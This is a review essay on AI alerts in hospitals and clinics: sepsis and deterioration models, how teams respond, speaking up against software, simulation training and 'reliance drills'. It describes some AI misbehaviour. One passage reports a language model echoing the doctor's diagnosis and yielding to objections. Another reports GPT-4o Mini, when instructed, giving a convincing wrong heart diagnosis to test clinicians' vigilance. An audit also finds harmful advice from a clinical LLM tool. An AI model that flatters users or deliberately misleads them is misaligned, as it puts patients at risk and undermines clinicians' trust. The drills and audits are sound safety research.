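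To limit false alarms, COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" and raises no alert when the patient's data look too unlike the data used to train the model (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). An unusual patient may still have sepsis, so this can also suppress a needed alert. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, passes uncertain scores to a language model that evaluates 19 possible conditions, including illnesses that resemble sepsis.

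### Four hospital programmes

Four American programmes have given the alert to different people:

| Programme | Who receives the alert | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | Rapid response nurses, who help deteriorating patients across the hospital | Monitor a list of patients and telephone the emergency doctor |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | The patient's clinicians | Review the alert and confirm it if they agree |
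| COMPOSER, San Diego | The patient's emergency nurse | Assesses the patient and decides whether to contact the doctor |
| Stanford deterioration programme | The patient's nurse and doctor together | Meet briefly and go through a checklist |

Duke chose rapid response nurses because an earlier alert system had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. When it launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018, the nurses followed patients on a tablet or phone and called the emergency doctor about every patient who met the sepsis criteria or was at high risk. Patients went onto the treatment list only after the attending physician had confirmed the diagnosis. The first version of the software let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the designers removed this option to keep every patient visible.

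The arrangement spares the emergency staff most false alarms, but other staff still have to deal with them. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, reports that on an average day 14 patients met the criteria and seven more were at high risk. That implies about 21 calls a day from nurses who also had urgent work elsewhere. Some calls were probably about patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, because the model's inputs included antibiotics and lactate tests, which doctors often order when they are worried about it.

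It is unclear whether Sepsis Watch helped patients. The review claims that it improved compliance with sepsis treatment guidelines, but gives compliance figures only from before the launch. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Duke had not yet reported any patient outcomes.

TREWS has better results, but they come from a problematic comparison. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Among the 6,877 with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones. Clinicians may respond promptly because the ward is quiet, the staff are experienced or the sepsis is easy to recognise, and any of these could itself improve survival. The researchers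 adjusted for how ill patients were, but could account only for what the records contained.

A study of cardiac arrest alerts has the same weakness in a more obvious form. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert had an arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others. But a patient who had an arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would apparently have counted among the others. This would make responding look beneficial even if it had no effect.

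Boussina and colleagues avoided that problem by including every patient with sepsis, whether or not anyone answered an alert. They compared 5,065 patients before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. Their statistical model predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, so they estimated a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. More than half of that reduction comes from the predicted rise rather than the observed fall. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group over the same months.

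The number of lives saved also looks large for the number of alerts. Nurses received 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 over the period. If a fifth were true, as in the earlier tests, about 225 patients with sepsis had an alert, and about 26 of them would have died at the predicted death rate. Saving 22 of those 26 is hard to believe. The alerts may have been more accurate in practice than in the tests, or the patients sicker than average. The months of preparation and teaching around the launch may also have led staff to look for sepsis in every patient, in which case only some of the lives saved were due to the model.

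Boussina and colleagues also found that patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify the doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the estimated wait was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. This is weak evidence that notifying the doctor saved time, since nurses presumably did so for the patients whose infections were most obvious.

### The Stanford huddle

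The Stanford programme has the strongest study design of the four. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that the electronic records supplier Epic calculates every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and doctor received an alert and instructions to meet, discuss possible causes and consider how to prevent further decline. The protocol did not require any particular treatment.

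*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second patient's team receives an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold of 65, the alert and the meeting are the likely cause. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the lines.

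Among 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, the alert reduced the share who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points. There was no such difference before the programme began, which makes it more likely that the alert caused the reduction. However, the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. They detected no change in deaths.

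Two of the three outcomes are also decisions by staff. A nurse and doctor who have just made a plan together may feel less need to call the rapid response team. Fewer calls might mean that patients are better, or only that staff are more confident. The effect on mortality would help settle the question, but the estimate was compatible with anything from a decrease of 6.4 percentage points to an increase of 5.6.

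The model behind Stanford's results was mediocre. In a local test, only about one in five alerts was followed by deterioration, and the alerts caught about one in five of the patients who deteriorated. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six scores in 362,926 hospital encounters. The Epic index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out without a computer. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for the Epic index. If the Stanford programme did help patients, most of the benefit probably came from getting the nurse and doctor to talk.

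### The Epic sepsis model

Epic also sells a separate sepsis model, which many hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in 2021. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct. Boussina and colleagues describe this as a substantial drop from the accuracy Epic had reported.

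The Michigan study measured the model's accuracy, not how teams responded to its alerts. A good response protocol might have reduced the effort wasted on false alarms, but it could not have helped the patients who never triggered an alert.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures describe an old version. A small randomised project at one hospital later found that patients whose clinicians had the Epic score spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Boussina and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown this benefit more widely. A hospital should therefore test the current version on its own records before switching on the alerts.

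### Graded warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check the record during the visit, so the warning goes to the clinician seeing the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three grades of response from the tool. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

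Penda had to adjust the tool repeatedly to prevent alert fatigue. In early tests, acknowledging a red warning set off another check, which could produce another warning. Before the designers added a green tick, clinicians waited for warnings that never came. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

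About 45% of visits started with a red warning, far more often than San Diego's nurses received a sepsis alert. The warnings were tolerable partly because mistakes were common. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that doctors reviewing the records found a treatment error in about 57% of visits conducted without the tool. With errors that common, a checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in about nine in ten of its warnings.

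The study randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool, and covered nearly 40,000 visits. In the main period, reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the reviewers saw only the written record, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes. Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the groups. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

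At first, the tool had little effect on what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians. This rate started at 35–40% in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach others, and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

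The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching is not the only possible explanation for the difference, because during the first month Penda also revised the warnings and made the software faster, after finding that many replies came too late to be useful. Ranking clinicians by how many red warnings they leave unresolved is risky because it rewards them for clearing warnings even when the warnings are wrong.

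*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an earlier version. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and found harmful advice in 115. Clinicians had followed it at least partly in 67 of these. They used the tool's advice to reduce a risk in their own notes in 118 visits, only about a fifth of the visits with such a risk. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but clinicians using a good checker should rarely follow harmful advice and should usually use the tool's advice to reduce risks in their notes.

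A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested how the graded version affected patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. This occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

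The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a modest one. Reviewers again judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. This time, Penda added no incentives to use it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of it. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28% of cases.

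The trial might have succeeded with the earlier study's coaching, but the two studies measured different things, and the earlier one had not found a significant benefit for patients either. The trial also began only four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may have just spent weeks learning from the tool, which would have made the two groups more alike.

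### The protocol or the model

None of these studies can show how much of the benefit came from the model. Gallo and colleagues state that they tested a package. Their design isolates the combined effect of receiving an alert and holding the meeting, but it doesn't test whether the Epic index chose the right patients. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021) had planned a stepped-wedge study of the programme, in which units start in turn, as the veterans' hospitals did with team training. That study would still have tested the model and the protocol together.

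Hospitals can run a team protocol with a much simpler trigger than an AI alert. In *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department*, a nurse called a team of doctors whenever a patient with a suspected infection scored at least three on a standard early warning score, and the team aimed to assess the patient within 15 minutes. A fair test of an AI alert would compare it with a programme like this, because a comparison with ordinary care would credit the AI with any benefit that came from the team.

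The best way to separate the two is a factorial trial, which tests every combination. A group of hospitals would randomly assign its wards to one of four arrangements. The death rates here are invented:

| | Ordinary alert | Alert with team protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| AI model | 9.8% | 8.8% |

In this example, the protocol lowers deaths by 0.8 percentage points with the simple score and 1.0 with the AI. The AI lowers them by 0.2 points with an ordinary alert and 0.4 with the protocol, so it is more useful when a team is ready to respond. A hospital that switched from the simple score with an ordinary alert to the AI with the protocol, and compared deaths before and after, would credit the AI with the full 1.2-point drop.

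*Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such an interaction. The researchers observed that hospital teams adopted AI more readily where they already followed a formal protocol, as with stroke alerts. The article is a perspective based on ongoing fieldwork and does not measure the effect on patients.

Only a large group of hospitals could run a trial big enough to detect an effect on deaths. The trial would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%, and more if it randomised whole wards. At the rate in Boussina's study, its two San Diego emergency departments would take more than nine years to see that many. Smaller effects, like the AI's in the invented example, would take far longer to detect.

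A single hospital could learn something useful at much lower cost by introducing the team protocol with NEWS as the trigger and running the AI silently, as Penda did for its comparison group. After a few months, it would know how many deteriorating patients the AI would have flagged that NEWS missed, how much earlier its alerts would have come, and how many extra false alarms the nurses would have had to answer.

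## Speaking up against the AI, and on its evidence

A protocol can bring a doctor to the bedside within minutes of an alert, but the doctor may then make the wrong decision while a nurse who doubts it keeps quiet. The crew at Portland had a similar problem. Airlines and hospitals have since worked out what a worried junior should say, and to whom. With AI, a nurse may also need to argue against a score that a doctor has accepted, or may be able to cite a score to support doubts about the doctor's plan.

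### Challenging twice

Under the two-challenge rule, a team member should voice a safety concern at least twice, and escalate it if nobody acknowledges it. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* requires the person challenged to acknowledge the concern, and a challenger who still isn't satisfied to go to a supervisor and tell the rest of the team. AHRQ recommends saving the rule for when a patient or colleague may be at high risk of harm.

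The military version goes further. Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, traces the rule to the army aviation manual, which lets a crew member take over another's critical duties after two challenges get no response. Flight Safety Foundation (1988) describes United Airlines' related "two-communication" rule, which told crews to suspect incapacitation when a colleague failed to respond properly. The rule addressed pilots who look normal but are briefly thinking poorly, such as one who stares at the gauges and does nothing while the aircraft drifts below its approach path.

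Graded assertiveness means stating a concern more firmly each time. AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* teaches it with three phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The speaker gives reasons along the way and notifies a supervisor if nobody acknowledges the safety issue. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* stresses that everyone in the organisation should recognise the terms. A surgeon who has never heard of CUS may hear a nurse's "I am uncomfortable" as only a remark about feelings. *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* reports that one maternity unit taught a four-step version (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) and also briefed senior staff on how to respond.

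The evidence that training clinicians to speak up works is mixed, and it comes from medicine without AI. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites a study in which anaesthesia residents who learned the two-challenge rule challenged other physicians more often, and more effectively, in simulated operations. But in a randomised trial, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2015) found that a workshop did not improve speaking up among fully qualified anaesthetists in Boston. A systematic review of interventions to improve psychological safety and speaking up (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found little research on what helps.

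Staff may also have good reasons for being indirect. In the simulation described in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, junior staff said they challenged weakly or not at all mainly because the patient was awake and could hear. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that researchers have concentrated on making subordinates braver and neglected what leaders do to keep them silent. If a doctor asks the nurse, "Does that score look right to you?", the nurse needs much less courage to question it.

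### A nurse, a resident and a score

Suppose a woman had bowel surgery two days ago. At 3 a.m., the hospital's software puts her at low risk of deterioration. Her nurse finds her pale and clammy, with a pulse of 115, up from 85 at midnight, and suspects internal bleeding. The resident, on the phone from another ward, sees the low score, decides the patient is in pain and prescribes morphine.

The nurse first says she is concerned and gives the two pulse readings. The resident replies that the score is low. The nurse then says she is uncomfortable giving morphine and waiting, because the score still uses the midnight pulse. This second challenge adds a fact the resident may not have known, so it is much better than repeating the first one more loudly. If he still won't come, she tells him this is a safety issue, calls the senior doctor and lets the resident know she has.

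The resident hasn't seen the patient and has taken his view largely from the score, which is based on old data. His agreement with the score therefore adds little evidence against the nurse's view. She could bring this out by asking what he would do if there were no score.

Suppose the score is high, the resident thinks the patient is stable, and the nurse has only a vague sense that something is wrong. The score gives her something to cite that doesn't depend on her rank. It won't settle the argument, because only one sepsis alert in seven was true on the ward in the earlier example, and a resident who knows this will reasonably ask what she found when she examined the patient.

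### When the challenged party is software

A resident who disagrees with a nurse can explain why. He may, for example, have already ordered a scan. He can also change his mind, accept responsibility for waiting or call a senior colleague. A risk score has no motive to explain and cannot accept responsibility, and it alerts someone else only if its designers built in that function.

Repeating a challenge makes sense with a person, who may not have heard it or taken it seriously. But a score stays the same until somebody enters new data, so the nurse should enter the new pulse and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, she still has to decide whether the software takes account of what worries her, since a sign such as clammy skin may not be among its inputs.

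A language model may have the opposite problem and give way too easily. In the American trial of GPT-4, the model's supposedly independent diagnoses often repeated the doctor's own. If a model withdraws its advice after two objections, the doctor learns very little about who was right, because the model might have done the same if the doctor had been wrong.

The challenge therefore has to reach a person, and the hospital has to decide who that is. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review, recommends clear procedures for nurses to report a suspected malfunction, override a wrong recommendation and escalate a concern without fear for their jobs. At 3:00 in the morning, a nurse needs the name and phone number of someone to call, because a form that somebody reads on Monday may help to fix the software but will be too late to help the patient.

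Software can also create an authority gradient. A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor's errors are usually noticeable, for example from an uncertain voice, but an AI may give a wrong answer confidently and a junior "may not feel able to question it." Seventeen of the 22 participants worried about such confident errors. These are opinions, but researchers have also tested what doctors do when an AI recommends something dangerous.

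### How intensive care doctors handled unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors through six simulated sepsis cases in London. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

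The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were for extreme underdoses or overdoses. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract says that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but this includes cases where the doctor did not stop the advice and only asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would probably have rejected it, which is plausible, but no senior doctor took part. The 83% figure better reflects what these doctors would have done alone. At that rate, about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without outside help.

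The rate in ordinary practice may be even lower than 83%. The unsafe doses were extreme, so they were easier to spot than a slightly wrong dose would be. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matters. Suppose a real tool gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and doctors behaved as they did here. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 275 of the 950 safe ones, so about seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Some of those decisions might still be sensible, because doctors disagree about doses in sepsis and a safe dose isn't always the best one. But a high rate of overruling wouldn't prove that a hospital's doctors were catching errors.

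Colleagues could have helped most by giving second opinions. Doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's advice, and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for one more often than the others (70% against 28%). As a result, they stopped or escalated about as many unsafe recommendations as their seniors. This protection depends on a senior colleague being available and willing to help.

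A researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about whether to stop the AI, in one of the doctor's two unsafe cases. The attempts failed in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, the nurse persuaded junior doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation to accept it. No doctor switched from accepting a recommendation to stopping it. Two doctors are too few to show how often this would happen, and Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the tool's limits and the legal position might have prevented it.

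A challenge pushes a decision towards whatever the challenger believes, so it doesn't always protect the patient, though crew resource management tends to treat it as a safeguard. A colleague who has accepted bad advice from an AI can use the phrases taught for raising concerns to press that advice on somebody who hasn't. Hospitals could reduce this risk by teaching staff to use the two-challenge rule to ask for a pause or another examination, and not to insist on a treatment because the software recommends it.

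Explanations from the AI did not seem to help the doctors much. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking recordings. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average against 704. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation, and the explanations beside it got little more than usual, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The doctors also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, so they probably rejected it because the dose looked wrong.

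In a larger experiment, doctors did better than the AI advising them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases and advice from an imperfect AI. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the poor advice prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. The 31.8% is a weak baseline, though, because it doesn't show how well doctors would have done without advice.

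### Speaking up on a machine's evidence

The doctors in the London study had only the scripted nurse with them when they made decisions, whereas *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) studied whole teams. The researchers randomly assigned 180 intensive care doctors and nurses, recruited during annual simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital, to 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a heart attack, septic shock, or multiple injuries and a collapsed lung.

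The AI was an adaptive ventilator that used continuous measurements to adjust a patient's breathing support, a job that doctors and nurses used to do. Everyone had used it for at least six months, and for almost three years on average.

A trained observer sorted 9,850 events in the videos into five kinds: getting information from a colleague, getting it from the ventilator, using other technology, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up, which meant voicing a doubt or contradicting a colleague. In one case of speaking up, a team member rejected a diagnosis of fluid around the heart because the ventilator showed very shallow breaths and one lung was hard to hear. Two intensive care specialists scored each team's treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

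They then looked at what happened immediately after each event. Speaking up made up about 8% of events in the higher-performing teams. If ventilator checks were unrelated to what came next, speaking up would also make up about 8% of the events immediately after a check. A z-value measures how far the actual count is above or below the expected count, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance.

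| What happened, and what came next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the ventilator, then proposed a hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Checked the ventilator, then spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then spoke up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, new hypotheses and doubts followed a look at the ventilator more often than chance would predict. In the weaker teams, neither pattern was clear. The paper prints a p-value of 0.012 for the z-value of 1.55, but that z-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, so the result could be due to chance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt based on a machine's data because they risk less embarrassment if the doubt turns out to be wrong. They also warn that staff who hide behind the technology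 may stop voicing their own doubts.

The result for speaking up is stronger than the one for hypotheses. Dividing the difference between two z-values by √2 gives a rough test of whether the groups differ. This gives about 3.0 for speaking up, a clear difference, but only 1.0 for hypotheses. The test makes differences look more certain than they are because it treats the events as independent, when a few talkative teams could have produced much of the pattern.

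The better teams checked the ventilator about 16 times in 20 minutes, compared with 19 for the weaker teams, and spoke up 5.7 times, compared with 4.7. None of the five behaviours differed significantly in frequency, so these results don't support telling hospital staff to consult the AI more.

The study also can't show that checking the ventilator caused better care. Skilled staff may be better at both reading a ventilator and treating patients. The negative values for asking a colleague may reflect how people take a history, since one question often leads to another before anyone proposes a diagnosis.

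The larger problem is that this AI did not offer a diagnosis or recommend a prescription. Staff used its readings to question each other, much as they might use a blood pressure monitor. The study is encouraging about staff using a machine's evidence to speak up to colleagues, but it provides no evidence about whether they would challenge a machine's advice.

### Machines that wait for an answer

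Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, built two CRM rules into an experimental software copilot for aircraft that would carry passengers short distances in cities. After reporting something important, the copilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge the message, and the pilot makes the final decision.

In one simulation, tall buildings interfere with the aircraft's GPS. The software detects that the GPS position disagrees with two other instruments, calculates the correct position and alerts the pilot. The pilot can agree that the GPS is unreliable or reject the warning. Later, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and breaks off the landing. The software brings up the GPS problem again, then suggests another landing site and gives reasons. The pilot can accept the suggestion or ask for alternatives.

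Bhattacharyya and colleagues used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system obeys a stated rule. One rule was that the system must not switch to another sensor if the pilot disagrees that the current one is unreliable. This protects the pilot's authority even when the pilot is wrong. The proof also assumes that the pilot answers every warning about a sensor. The researchers left the handling of late and missing answers to future work, although United's rule addressed the problem of a colleague who doesn't answer.

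A sepsis alert that stays open until a doctor acknowledges it works the same way. A hospital could add the escalation that the copilot lacks by having the software call a second doctor if the first doesn't answer, but false alarms would lead to many unnecessary calls. If doctors left a third of the 114 alerts in the earlier ward example unanswered, whether true or false, the software would call a second doctor 38 times, and about 33 of those calls would be about patients without sepsis. It would be better to escalate only when the risk is very high or the patient's measurements have worsened since the first alert.

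### Whether to call it a colleague

Software that waits for an answer and repeats a concern starts to resemble a member of the team, and researchers disagree about whether to call it one. Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, argue for calling AI a team member as a teaching device. Doctors and nurses cite an AI's output in discussion, defer to it or overrule it, and Yuh and colleagues think courses that treat AI as "merely another stethoscope" will leave students unprepared for this. They want teams to question an algorithm as routinely as a senior colleague's plan, and propose the two-challenge rule as a model.

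Other papers use similar language for different purposes. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses "teaming" to describe a process of working together, without implying that the AI has human-like agency. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a radiology commentary, calls for AI "teammates" as an alternative to AI that practises medicine independently. Its best examples are programs that save doctors time by drafting clinical notes, though there is little need for such programs to be teammates.

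Critics object that calling software a colleague invites people to trust it as they would a person. Unlike a human colleague, an AI has no licence to lose and cannot answer for a mistake. The term may also help a hospital or manufacturer deflect blame. Yuh and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and add that clinicians already tend to experience fluent AI as a thinking partner. They prefer the technical term "consequential participant", and accept that the colleague metaphor is worth using only if it makes AI easier to question.

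None of these papers tests whether calling an AI a "colleague" affects how clinicians respond to its advice. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which doctors did worse when given inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist. This suggests that changing the name may matter less than either side thinks, although "AI colleague" was not one of the labels. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups of clinicians the same tool, call it a colleague for one group and software for the other, and count how much wrong advice each group follows.

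Until somebody runs that test, the critics have the better case, because the useful parts of the proposal don't depend on what the software is called. Yuh and colleagues want explicit rules for accepting or overriding an AI, and a record of who decided what and why. The nurse on the surgical ward needs to know that the score may be out of date, that she is allowed to disregard it and whom to call, and a hospital can teach her this while describing the software as a risk score.

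## Training for AI errors and practising without AI

A nurse can learn in a minute that a risk score may be out of date, but whether she acts on that at 3 a.m., when the doctor on the phone trusts the score, probably depends on practice. Airlines make crews practise for such moments in simulators, and some doctors want hospitals to do the same for AI errors. These doctors also worry that clinicians who always work with AI will lose the skills they need when it is wrong or unavailable.

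### From a simulated flight to a simulated case

In line-oriented flight training, a captain and first officer fly a complete route in a simulator, with the usual briefing, paperwork and radio calls. The instructor introduces a fault, such as a failing hydraulic pump or an autopilot that levels off at the wrong altitude, and lets the crew deal with it without help. Afterwards, they discuss who noticed the fault, who kept flying the aircraft and what each pilot left unsaid.

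Europe requires 48 hours in the simulator every three years, or about two working days a year. Ong and colleagues note that other jurisdictions set their own rules. Medicine has a few similar rehearsals. Eye surgeons, for example, have drills for losing vitreous, the gel inside the eye, during an operation, but hospitals often run them ad hoc.

A session on the imaginary sepsis adviser might take a doctor and two nurses an hour:

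1. The instructor explains what the adviser does, which data it uses and what it cannot take into account, such as fluid that nobody has charted. The team doesn't learn whether it will be wrong today.
2. The team treats a mannequin. The patient has had three litres of fluid in the emergency department, none of it in the record, and the adviser recommends another litre. In a second case, the screen goes blank halfway through.
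3. An observer writes down who first doubted the recommendation, how long that took, what they checked, whether they told anyone and what dose the patient got.
4. In the debriefing, the instructor asks why they trusted the adviser or didn't, and whether anybody had a doubt and kept quiet.

In some simulator cases, the AI adviser should give good advice that looks odd. Otherwise the team will learn that overruling it is always the right answer.

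Most of this procedure follows *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026), an agenda for research and teaching. They also want the simulated AI to have the real product's delays, typical failures and way of expressing uncertainty. Practising with a simulated AI that always responds immediately and indicates when it is uncertain would be poor preparation for using a product that is sometimes slow and doesn't indicate uncertainty.

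Scoring the session is harder than running it because existing checklists for rating teamwork in operating theatres and emergency teams are designed for people working with people. Shaikh and Eppich point out that these checklists don't cover whether a team trusts the AI to the right degree, asks it for information it holds, or overrules it for good reasons. Until someone validates a new scale, a hospital can count simple things, such as how many wrong doses the mannequin received.

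### Whether the training carries over to patients

A team that catches a wrong dose in a simulator may still miss it on a busy ward. Shaikh and Eppich say the field urgently needs studies that follow trainees from simulation into clinical work with AI, and they cite none. The case for simulating AI failure therefore relies on evidence from aviation and from medical simulation without AI.

The nearest results from clinical AI are not very encouraging. The Pakistani doctors who did much worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. In Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, unresolved warnings fell after coaching, but the coaches encouraged clinicians to respond to warnings and didn't teach them to spot bad ones.

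A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to the training and, a few months later, have specialists review ordinary cases in which the AI had been wrong. The main results would be the share of wrong advice each group followed and the share of correct advice it rejected.

### Planting errors on purpose

Another way to test how clinicians respond to AI errors is to give them wrong advice at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI's output and see whether users notice. It compares this with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

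In a medical example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the system blocks the email and flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant on the AI.

The AI itself can produce the mistakes used in training. Hunter and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o Mini which heart disorder goes with a widely split second heart sound. The model usually gives the correct answer, a hole between the two upper chambers. When instructed to mislead the user, its answer was a narrowed valve, with a short, convincing explanation.

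Hunter and colleagues describe five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm, and correct any over-reliance. Patients need protection throughout:

- The wrong output must not be able to reach a patient, which is why the email system blocks the message.
- A manager chooses the time so that a drill doesn't coincide with an emergency, and doctors can suspend drills.
- Afterwards someone checks that the mistake did no damage and tells the doctor about it.
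- Where staff could not reliably stop the drill in time, or could not reverse the decision, it belongs in a training room.

Under the last of these rules, a hospital should not plant a wrong dose in the sepsis adviser while it is in use on real patients, because a busy nurse might set the pump before anyone could intervene. Email is a much safer place to start because a short delay there seldom matters.

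The drills may also cause staff to worry about being tricked, switch to an AI that nobody monitors, or start rejecting good advice. A doctor who rejected everything would pass every drill, so the results mean little unless the hospital also records how often each doctor rejects correct output.

Failing a drill also doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following the AI on a problem one would have solved better alone. A doctor who accepts the AI's wrong heart diagnosis may not know what a split second heart sound means, and would then need a cardiology lesson more than a warning about AI. To tell over-reliance from a gap in knowledge, the hospital would have to know how the doctor does on similar questions without AI.

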